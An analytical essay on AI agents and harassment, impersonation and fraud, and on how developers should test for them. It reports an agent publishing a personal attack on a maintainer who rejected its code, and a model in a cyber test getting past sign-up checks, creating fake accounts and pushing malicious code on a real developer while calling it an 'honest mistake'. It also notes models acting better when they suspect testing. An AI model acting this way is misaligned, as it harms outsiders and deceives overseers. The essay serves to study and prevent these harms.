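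More apparent senders mean more work for the victim, who has to read, report or block each account. A commenter on The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* described deleting a social media page after a stalker used 300 bots to send insults containing personal information. This is a single unverified report, and the bots may have been much simpler than today's agents, but it illustrates how sheer volume can force someone offline.

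Automating text could expand harassment more than fraud, because some limits on fraud do not apply to harassment. A scammer who automates conversation still has to collect payments and launder them, whereas a harasser succeeds once the victim or her employer reads the message. Harassers do need accounts that survive moderation, but an hour may be long enough to post an accusation, while a romance scam needs an account that lasts for weeks.

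Harassment usually earns nothing. Organisations that commit fraud will use any saving to reach more victims, but most people have no wish to torment thousands of strangers. The more likely danger is that many more people with an ordinary grudge could do what previously took an obsessive stalker or an organised mob. Political groups and governments are an exception, since they may have many critics to silence.

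### Impersonation and sexual images

Impersonation for money works by deceiving the victim, but when the purpose is humiliation, the victim is the person being impersonated, who may take no part in the exchange. Someone could open an account in a journalist's name and post racist remarks, or send her editor a recording in which a copy of her voice admits to inventing a source. Her reputation suffers because other people believe the posts or the recording, so a test of whether a model can persuade its conversation partner would miss the main harm.

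Sexual images made without consent can cause harm even if they deceive nobody. A girl whose classmate circulates a fake nude picture of her is humiliated even if the classmate tells everyone it is fake. Records of where an image came from, which OpenAI offered as part of its answer to persuasion risks, would therefore help only with harm that depends on deception.

Image generators can produce such pictures without an agent. An agent could collect photographs of the victim, find her classmates or colleagues, send them the pictures, and post the pictures again after a platform removes them. It could also threaten her with publication, which is intimidation even if nothing appears online. Agents would therefore mostly add persistent, targeted distribution to what existing tools can already do.

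### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to the library. Willison (2026), a software developer who wrote about the case at the time, thought the proposal was clearly AI-generated. Shambaugh closed the proposal, and the account replied with a link to a blog post attacking him.

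In the post, which was about 1,100 words long, the agent accused Shambaugh of "gatekeeping" and of rejecting the code because an AI agent wrote it. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, had searched his past contributions for evidence of hypocrisy, according to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*. The agent later published an apology.

The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model use tools and act for long periods. Its operator came forward anonymously and, in an account Shambaugh published on The Shamblog, described the agent as a social experiment in contributing to scientific software. The operator had told it to find bugs, propose fixes, blog often and manage its own schedule. When it mentioned comments on its work, the operator usually told it to respond without asking.

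The operator denies ordering the attack or reading the post before it appeared. In one sentence of the denial, the operator literally admits to telling the agent what to say, but the context suggests a missing "not". After the agent passed on the angry reaction, the operator's only response was "you should act more professional", and the agent kept running for six more days.

The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down if it was right, to call things out, to champion free speech and not to be an asshole. It contained none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. The agent could edit the file, and the operator claims not to know when some of the more combative lines were added.

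Activity records support part of this version of events. In an earlier post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh explained that the agent had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours into that period. No person could easily have kept up that pace by hand. But the pattern shows only that software was running the account, since an operator could have ordered the attack with one short message. Nobody has released the private messages between the operator and the agent.

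Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while posing as an AI. These estimates are reasonable, and he is right to be uncertain. The operator has an incentive to minimise their part, and 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* notes that people had posed as agents on Moltbook, a social network meant for AI agents.

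Anthropic (2026) is less doubtful and treats the case as a real-world warning sign of "agentic misalignment", its term for harmful conduct by models acting with a high degree of autonomy. This reading is the most likely one, but it depends largely on an anonymous person's account. There is stronger evidence that the operator was careless than that the agent acted independently, because the operator admits to giving it public accounts, little supervision and standing permission to answer critics.

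Shambaugh was unusually well placed to respond. He recognised the author as an AI agent, knew how such agents worked, and had already removed his personal details from data brokers' records. He spent hours that day writing a public reply. Even so, a reporter at the news site Ars Technica who used AI while covering the story attributed invented quotations to him, and the site had to retract them. A person with less time or technical knowledge might have found it much harder to correct the record.

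### The fake accounts of Claude Mythos 5

In the July 2026 case, the agent's operator is known. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well models could carry out cyberattacks, and it had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it did not tell the model to deceive anyone, but it did not specifically forbid social engineering either.

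Some of the instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended solution. In the worst run, after permitted methods failed, the model looked for software that a machine in the test network might download from the code-sharing site GitHub. It chose a project whose maintainers had no connection to the test. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the model used the Tor anonymity network and a proxy service to get past GitHub's sign-up checks.

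The model then submitted malicious code and emailed the maintainer to urge its approval. When an outside developer warned that the code was dangerous, the model used a fake account to vouch for it. It called the problem an "honest mistake", appeared to fix it, and tried to add the malicious code again, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). It continued until the run reached its length limit. The maintainer never approved the code.

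The purpose was to win a hacking exercise, but the methods were those of agent-run harassment: researching the target, writing as what appeared to be several senders, and persisting after a refusal. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It's unclear how far AISI considered the maintainer's time or distress, which are harder to detect than a compromised computer.

AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the evaluation's 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took such actions, affecting real people and organisations, in nine of its 43 runs. The faulty instructions only partly explain these actions, because the model sometimes went beyond the task even when it had what it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

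Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as simulated "personas". Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested whether better information would have stopped it (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). They restarted the run in a simulation, just before the model submitted the malicious code, and edited the summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise.

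The model continued the attack in every run with all 16 additions. But when the researchers asked it directly, it usually acknowledged that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped the attack in all but three of 25 runs. A developer therefore cannot safely infer from an agent's answers to questions about right and wrong how it will treat people during a long task.

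The model often had poor reasons for doubting that the maintainer was real. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the project was a planted target, although many human developers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", because the mistakes consistently favoured continuing the task. Such reasoning also makes monitoring harder, because a monitor that reads it may find a plausible explanation of why nobody real is at risk.

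AISI's summary of the investigation (AISI, 2026) treats the incident as a failure of alignment, meaning the model did not reliably act as intended or respect its limits. Constantin reports that Anthropic also called it "a serious failure of alignment". Neither organisation treats it as someone misusing the model.

### Misuse or the model's own conduct

A misuse threat model starts from a person who wants to cause harm, so it works well for the man with a grudge against the journalist but less well for the two incidents.

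| Case | What the person asked for | What the agent did | Likely classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local journalist (hypothetical) | A campaign of abuse | Carried it out | Misuse |
| Scott Shambaugh | Code contributions, a blog and replies to comments | Published a personal attack | Uncertain; probably the agent's own conduct, made possible by a careless operator |
| Mythos 5 | Data from a test network | Deceived and pressured an outsider | The model's own conduct |

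Threat models for a system's own conduct do not necessarily fill the gap, because they mostly address much larger harms. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) places such conduct under "misalignment in high-stakes settings", and its conclusions about use by outside customers concern catastrophic harm. An attack on one volunteer programmer could be consistent with a finding that catastrophe is unlikely. OpenAI's definition of loss of control includes extortion and theft by a model, but a hostile blog post is neither extortion nor theft.

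Harassment could therefore be left out of both kinds of threat model, one because no malicious person is involved and the other because the harm is too small. Developers could avoid this by basing a threat model on the injury, such as that caused when an agent with public accounts repeatedly attacks or deceives an identifiable person. They would then test agents in two cases, one where the user requests the attack and one where the user requests only an ordinary task that the target obstructs. OpenAI already covers both possibilities for autonomous replication, which is one of its research categories.

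The choice of remedy still depends on whether a user directed the harassment or the agent started it unprompted. Banning a malicious user makes sense, but banning the operator of a badly behaved agent leaves the same model available to everyone else. Better training might prevent unprompted attacks without stopping a determined harasser who uses an open-weight model. In Shambaugh's case, the operator switched between models from different companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

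These two incidents are not enough to estimate how often agents attack people unprompted. AISI's test removed safeguards that ordinary users would face, and the agent that targeted Shambaugh may have been following an order. In August, AISI saw no clear indication of activity like Mythos 5's outside testing. The Shambaugh incident was milder and involved no malicious code, but it happened on the open internet and involved an agent that an anonymous hobbyist could set up.

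### What the tests measure

Muse Spark 1.1 had a compliance rate of 3.4% on AgentHarm, a benchmark that covers harassment along with fraud, cybercrime and other harms. Its rate for harassment alone could be much higher. If a tenth of the tasks concerned harassment, a model could comply with 34% of those, refuse everything else, and still score 3.4%.

A low AgentHarm score also would not rule out a case like Shambaugh's. The benchmark measures what a model does when someone makes a harmful request, and the operator of the agent in his case claims to have made none. To test a model's own conduct, evaluators have to give it an innocent task and an obstacle, then observe what it does to the people in its way.

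Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges. They measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Developer | Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
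| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Creating fake identities is a better measure of harassment than the final step, trying to deliver malicious code, because the fake identities matter to the maintainer who receives the messages whether or not any code follows. Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27% of its runs, more than three times as often as it tried to deliver malicious code. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) also lists creating fake identities among that model's unsanctioned actions.

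The low rates for newer Anthropic models are encouraging but hard to interpret. Those models more often suspected that their alignment was being tested, which could have made them behave better than they would in ordinary use. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that improved training may have helped, but AISI cannot rule out that awareness of the test explains the change. GPT-6 Astra's rate is also uncertain, because in 89% of runs it stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, and it might behave differently with real people.

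GPT-5.5's score of zero is also only partly reassuring. When that model, Mythos 5 or Opus 4.8 stopped short of an attack, the main reason it gave in its reasoning was a practical barrier, such as difficulty opening an account. Opus 5 and the newer Anthropic models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. A model that stops only because it cannot get an account may become more dangerous as its skills improve.

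None of these tests measures the effect on a victim. A harassment test would need to track how many accounts an agent kept active, how long it continued after the target asked it to stop, and how many other people it contacted. Cases involving sexual images are hard even to count, because a picture can circulate in a private group for months before the person in it finds out. Reports to platforms or police would miss those cases, and a count of generated images would not show how many were shared.

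### A separate measure or a targeted law

The argument for a rights-based measure is that privacy, safety and freedom of expression matter even when their loss can't be measured in money. Developers could assess how many people an agent targets, how long the abuse lasts, whether victims can undo it, and whether they withdraw from work or public life. By that measure, silencing 20,000 journalists would be an extreme harm. The EU's Code, which refers to privacy and freedom of expression, offers a precedent.

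Harassment is hard to separate from legitimate criticism. The agent that attacked Shambaugh presented its post as a complaint about unfair treatment, and a rule strict enough to block every such post could also block a customer's angry but accurate review. Sexual image abuse is much easier to define, because the central question is whether the person depicted consented. A rights-based category could start with sexual images made or shared without consent and fake identities used to pursue a named person, before it tried to cover hostile speech in general.

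Opponents of a release gate can reply that targeted laws already address the clearest cases. The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including images made with AI. It also requires platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The law applies whichever model produced the image, including open-weight models that their developers can no longer control. Because it penalises only the harmful act, it does not restrict a model's harmless uses.

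That argument is strong when a person decides to publish the images, but weaker when an agent keeps publishing them. If an agent posted an altered copy from a new account every ten minutes, it could post 288 copies before the deadline for removing the first. The victim also has to discover the image and request its removal. The law does not cover most of the abuse directed at the journalist, because it is text.

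A law against knowing publication is also hard to apply to a model's own conduct. The operator of the agent that attacked Shambaugh claims not to have read the post before it appeared, so a similar rule for defamatory posts might not cover them. Shambaugh's proposals on The Shamblog address this more directly, with ways to identify AI agents, trace them to their owners and hold operators liable for what they do. Such rules would give operators a reason to supervise their agents, but they would not correct a model that deceives people to finish an ordinary task. Only the developer can retrain that model, so the case for testing before release is stronger for unprompted attacks than for images that a person chooses to publish.

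## What each view would change in testing and release decisions

A hypothetical developer has trained an agent that can browse the web, make phone calls and keep notes for months, and plans to sell access through its own service in eight weeks. Nobody has noticed yet that the agent can keep up 1,000 friendly conversations for six weeks with one person supervising, or that it can get 20% of its fake accounts past a platform's identity checks. But it is bad at laundering money, and banks would freeze 90% of what it tried to move.

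### One agent under three sets of rules

A developer that limits its framework to catastrophic events would start with biological, chemical and cyber tests, using a version of the agent that rarely refuses. Its ordinary safety staff would check whether the agent refuses to commit fraud. They might also run a persuasion test such as MakeMePay, which OpenAI has reported in its system cards. As Squire describes it, one model plays a con artist and tries to get money from a second model that has just received $100. Testers record how often the second model pays, and how much. The staff might learn that the agent is persuasive, but none of these tests would reveal the 1,000 conversations or the fake accounts.

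An internal group like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group would review the weapons and cyber results, and company leaders would decide on release. A worrying cyber result can stop work quickly. In Astra's case, OpenAI announced a pause on some internal work the day after concluding that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. No rule would require a similar response to a fraud result, although managers could choose to delay the release. The imagined agent would probably go on sale on schedule, and the developer would learn about mass scams from its monitoring.

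A developer that lists large-scale fraud as a catastrophic outcome, as Meta does, would write down how an agent could cause it and identify the steps that now limit scammers. Its testers would build a mock platform and a mock bank, remove the agent's refusals, and have the agent open accounts and move money. They would find the 20% success rate and the agent's weakness at laundering money.

Under rules like Meta's, a named executive would then decide on release. Automating a single step can be enough for a high-risk rating, so the fake accounts might justify one. With that rating, the release would have to wait until safeguards, such as a cap on the number of accounts each customer can connect, reduced the risk. But the executive could cite the laundering result and rate the risk lower. Meta has published no threshold for either ability, so the decision would depend heavily on judgement.

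A developer with a separate category for fraud would run the same mock tests and add long conversations with simulated victims, without first asking whether the harm could be catastrophic. It would already have published how it would respond to the results. A high score on the conversations might lead to closer monitoring and a warning to banks and platforms. The developer would delay release only if the agent could get most of its accounts past identity checks and most of its money past bank controls. The fraud team could choose the milder responses and would refer only results near the upper limit to the group that reviews weapons tests. The imagined agent would be released on schedule with an account cap, and platforms would have some warning that it could defeat their checks.

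The decision should also depend on how the company releases the model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates yearly harm from misuse by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance that each succeeds and the harm from each success. It then adjusts the result for access: general access through the developer's service counts as 1, restricted access counts as less, and open weights can count as more. An account cap would not stop a criminal who had downloaded the agent, so a developer planning to publish the weights would need a stricter limit.

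### Release gates and monitoring

A release gate suits rare, irreversible harm because a developer learns so little by waiting to see whether the harm occurs. If a model raised the yearly chance of a biological attack from 0.1% to 1%, an attack would be ten times as likely, but the chance of a year without one would fall only from 99.9% to 99%. The developer would therefore learn almost nothing about the added risk from a year without an attack. Monitoring might still catch someone preparing an attack, but the developer has to measure the model's capability before release.

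Fraud is common enough for a rise to show up in complaint counts. The FBI received just over a million complaints of online crime in 2025, or about 19,000 a week. If they arrived independently at a steady rate, the weekly number would usually stay within about 280 of the average, so a 5% rise, which would add nearly 1,000 complaints, would stand out in a single week. Real complaints vary with holidays and news coverage, romance scam victims complain late, and the total would not show which model was responsible. Even so, investigators would have complaints to study long before yearly losses had multiplied.

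Other recent work supports a similar division. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists misuse and crime among the areas where current pressure is greatest, but calls for evaluation before deployment where consequences are severe and hard to reverse. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, report that growing misuse has shown that prevention alone is not enough. They and their contributors made "societal resilience" (preparing society for failures and misuse) a main area of research. They also want better ways to monitor groups of deployed agents, so that defenders can shut down coordinated campaigns.

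Some harassment, such as sharing sexual images without consent, is frequent and irreversible. Monitoring may help later victims but will often come too late for the person in the images. Developers therefore have good reason to test for this abuse before release, even though no single case is catastrophic by OpenAI's definition.

### What a fraud test is worth

A test is worth paying for only if its result could change a decision. Suppose a full fraud test costs $300,000 and runs alongside the other tests, so it causes no delay. The developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent can run mass scams. If it can, criminals will take $200 million before monitoring stops them. Account caps and identity checks would prevent 60% of that loss but cost the developer and its honest customers $20 million.

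Without the test, the cheapest choice is to release the agent with no extra controls, at an expected cost of $20 million. Always adding the controls would cost an expected $28 million. Suppose the test flags a dangerous agent 80% of the time and a harmless one 10% of the time, and the developer adds the controls only if the test flags the agent.

| Agent | Test result | Probability | Cost if this happens | Contribution to expected cost |
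|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Flagged | 8% | $100 million | $8.0 million |
| Dangerous | Missed | 2% | $200 million | $4.0 million |
| Harmless | Flagged | 9% | $20 million | $1.8 million |
| Harmless | Cleared | 81% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | 100% | | $13.8 million |

The test lowers the expected cost by $6.2 million, about 20 times its price.

The same test would be worth nothing if the only possible response were an eight-week delay costing $80 million. If the test flags the agent, there is a 47% chance that the agent is dangerous, and the expected loss is $94 million. A delay that prevented 60% of that loss would save about $56 million, less than its cost, so the developer would do better to release the agent whatever the test showed.

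The delay could easily be worthwhile when the risk is a pathogen. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance that a model is dangerous, and the loss would be $100 billion if it is. If an equally accurate test flagged the model, the chance of danger would still be only about 4%, but the same delay would save $2.3 billion on average. This is a strong argument for giving fraud tests milder consequences than weapons tests.

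These figures are invented, and a real developer would struggle to replace them with real ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that OpenAI's framework attached no probabilities to the level of risk it would tolerate. The example also combines costs that fall on different people, since the victims would lose the $200 million and the company would pay for the test. A company that considered only its own costs might never run the test. *The Perils of Agency* (2026), which draws on interviews with people who build agents, found that they put risks to their own products ahead of broader ones. Outside rules, such as the EU's AI Act, helped persuade them to give risks higher priority.

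Developers can save money by starting with cheap tests. EU law requires regulators to keep burdens in proportion to their benefits, and *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) describes how this approach could work under the AI Act. If a model clearly fails a simplified task, evaluators may be able to rule out a high risk. They move to longer and more realistic tests if the result is unclear or worrying, or if the first test has become too easy. OpenAI's newer framework also provides for lighter tests between full assessments, such as when the company updates a model.

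For fraud, the cheapest test may already be too easy. Squire's whole experiment cost at most $18 to run, but most of the models readily played the scammer. A developer could use such a test to find models that refuse, but most new agents would still need tests with mock accounts and payments. If getting accounts and laundering money limit scammers more than conversation does, those tests also better meet another of Mougan and colleagues' criteria, that an evaluation be specific to the risk.

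### Measures for high-volume harm

A weapons threshold usually describes something a model can help a person do. For fraud, a developer also needs to know how cheaply, how often and for how long a model can carry it out. Researchers have measured parts of this, mostly in simulations.

| Measure | Existing evidence | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per successful victim | About 2.5 cents per simulated payment | Squire | Measured in simulation |
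| Types of victim a model can reliably defraud | Between none and four of four simulated types | Squire | Measured in simulation |
| Conversations one operator can supervise | Dozens at once for a human scam worker | Gressel and colleagues | Human baseline only; new proposal for agents |
| Share of scam stages completed without a human | Grades for advice at six stages | Mai and colleagues | New proposal for agents |
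| Time until an account is stopped | No running times from Anthropic or OpenAI for their main scam cases | None | New proposal |

Cost per victim is easy to confuse with cost per message. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) found that a tailored phishing email costs between $0.002 and $0.004 to generate. Each victim would cost the criminal 20 to 40 cents if one email in 100 led to a payment, or $20 to $40 if one in 10,000 did. Squire's figure counts payments, though only simulated ones, and includes the computing for both sides of the conversation. Neither figure includes the cost of accounts or money laundering.

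Squire also rates each model by how many of the four types of buyer paid it in at least 60% of conversations. Kimi K3 scored four, six models scored three, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 scored zero. This count is more informative than a single average because a rise from three to four means a model has begun to get the most guarded buyers to pay.

To measure supervision, testers could add simulated victims until the operator no longer caught the agent's mistakes. To measure the share of stages an agent can complete alone, they could start from the scale Mai and colleagues used to grade models' answers. Its top two levels are for tools that carry out tasks with human oversight or with minimal human direction, and very few answers reached them. Testers could let an agent attempt each stage without help and count those it finishes.

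To measure how long its monitoring team takes to stop a scam account, a developer could have other staff open accounts that scam simulated victims, without telling that team. This would test the narrow view's assumption that monitoring stops fraud while the losses are still small.

### The costs of including fraud

Testing for fraud takes staff time. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which proposes closer outside scrutiny of AI developers, recommends that evaluators' capacity and expertise grow with the scope of their work. If a developer adds fraud without hiring anyone, it will probably take staff from the cyber team to build the mock bank, because that team already knows how to test agents in simulated networks. Meta avoided some of this by hiring Charlemagne Labs, but executives still have to weigh the results themselves.

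Pressure to improve a fraud score could also make a model refuse legitimate requests. Mai and colleagues found that models gave more help when a user split a crime into harmless-sounding requests than when the user admitted the purpose. Training a model to refuse those requests might make it also refuse a bank's security trainer, a crime novelist or a salesperson writing a fifth follow-up email. Stricter content filters could also block legitimate messages. Gressel and colleagues ran three popular filters on romance scam conversations, and the filters detected none of them because the messages looked like ordinary friendly talk, which a stricter filter would also block.

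In some cases, a developer can train the model to protect the victim's money instead of refusing. Claude Opus 5.5 did this in Squire's test by letting buyers pay on delivery, and it openly declined to follow the scam script in 44 conversations.

Identity checks also have drawbacks. Scam compounds can buy identities cheaply, while a journalist hiding from a harasser might have to give a company her real name to use its agent. Anterola and colleagues also warn against assuming that the checks work. Auditors would need to know how often the checks accept false identities, how often criminals take over genuine accounts, and how easily criminals get access through someone else.

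A threshold can also become meaningless if every new model crosses it. In Anterola and colleagues' model of cybercrime, public access to an AI model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview adds $67.9 billion of harm a year. They compare this with a reference figure of $1 billion, which they take from California's law but apply to a yearly total. To stay below it, the developer would have to cut effective access to about 1.5% of the public level. A company that adopted this threshold would have to withhold its best models from the public, and would more probably start ignoring the threshold instead.

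About 73% of the estimated harm comes from phishing, common malware and business email compromise, in which criminals typically pose as an executive or supplier to obtain a payment. A cyber threshold based on total harm would therefore include a good deal of fraud. Anterola and colleagues chose many of the inputs, including the split between types of crime, so the exact figures are only illustrative. But the estimated total would still exceed $18 billion if defenders prevented all the harm from these common crimes.

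Comparing each model only with its competitors causes the opposite problem, a gradual rise in danger that the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". A developer could publish two comparisons, one with current models and one with the tools available at a fixed date.

### The costs of leaving it out

If a framework omits fraud, the developer doesn't have to state in advance how much help to scammers would be too much. Anterola and colleagues describe the effect of a similar omission for cyberattacks. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in two of ten attempts. OpenAI classified the model as High and introduced safeguards and a restricted access programme. Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts, but Anthropic's framework had no cyber threshold, so it required no response to the result. Anthropic could still take precautions,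 but outsiders had no published threshold to judge them against.

Omitting fraud from a framework also leaves regulators with less to enforce. California's SB 53 penalises a developer for failing to follow its own framework, as Anterola and colleagues point out, so the state cannot enforce a commitment on fraud that the developer never made. The EU's Code of Practice still requires signatories to report serious harm, but only after it has occurred.

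The developer may also never write a fraud scenario. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that early choices about scope determine which kinds of harm an organisation emphasises, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

If a developer excludes these harms from its threat model, the lack of a baseline will be the hardest loss to make up later. Suppose it finds in 2028 that its agent can complete five of six scam stages alone. It will want to know whether the previous year's agent completed two or four, but it can find out only if it kept the old model and the software around it. Including these harms does not guarantee a usable baseline, since Meta's scores from April and July 2026 are not comparable.

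Outside researchers could supply part of the missing record. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) studies AI agents that pose as victims to draw information out of scammers. Researchers could use the same conversations to estimate what share of scammers are automated and whether it is growing. These estimates might become less reliable over time, because scammers can use their own agents to screen out fake victims.
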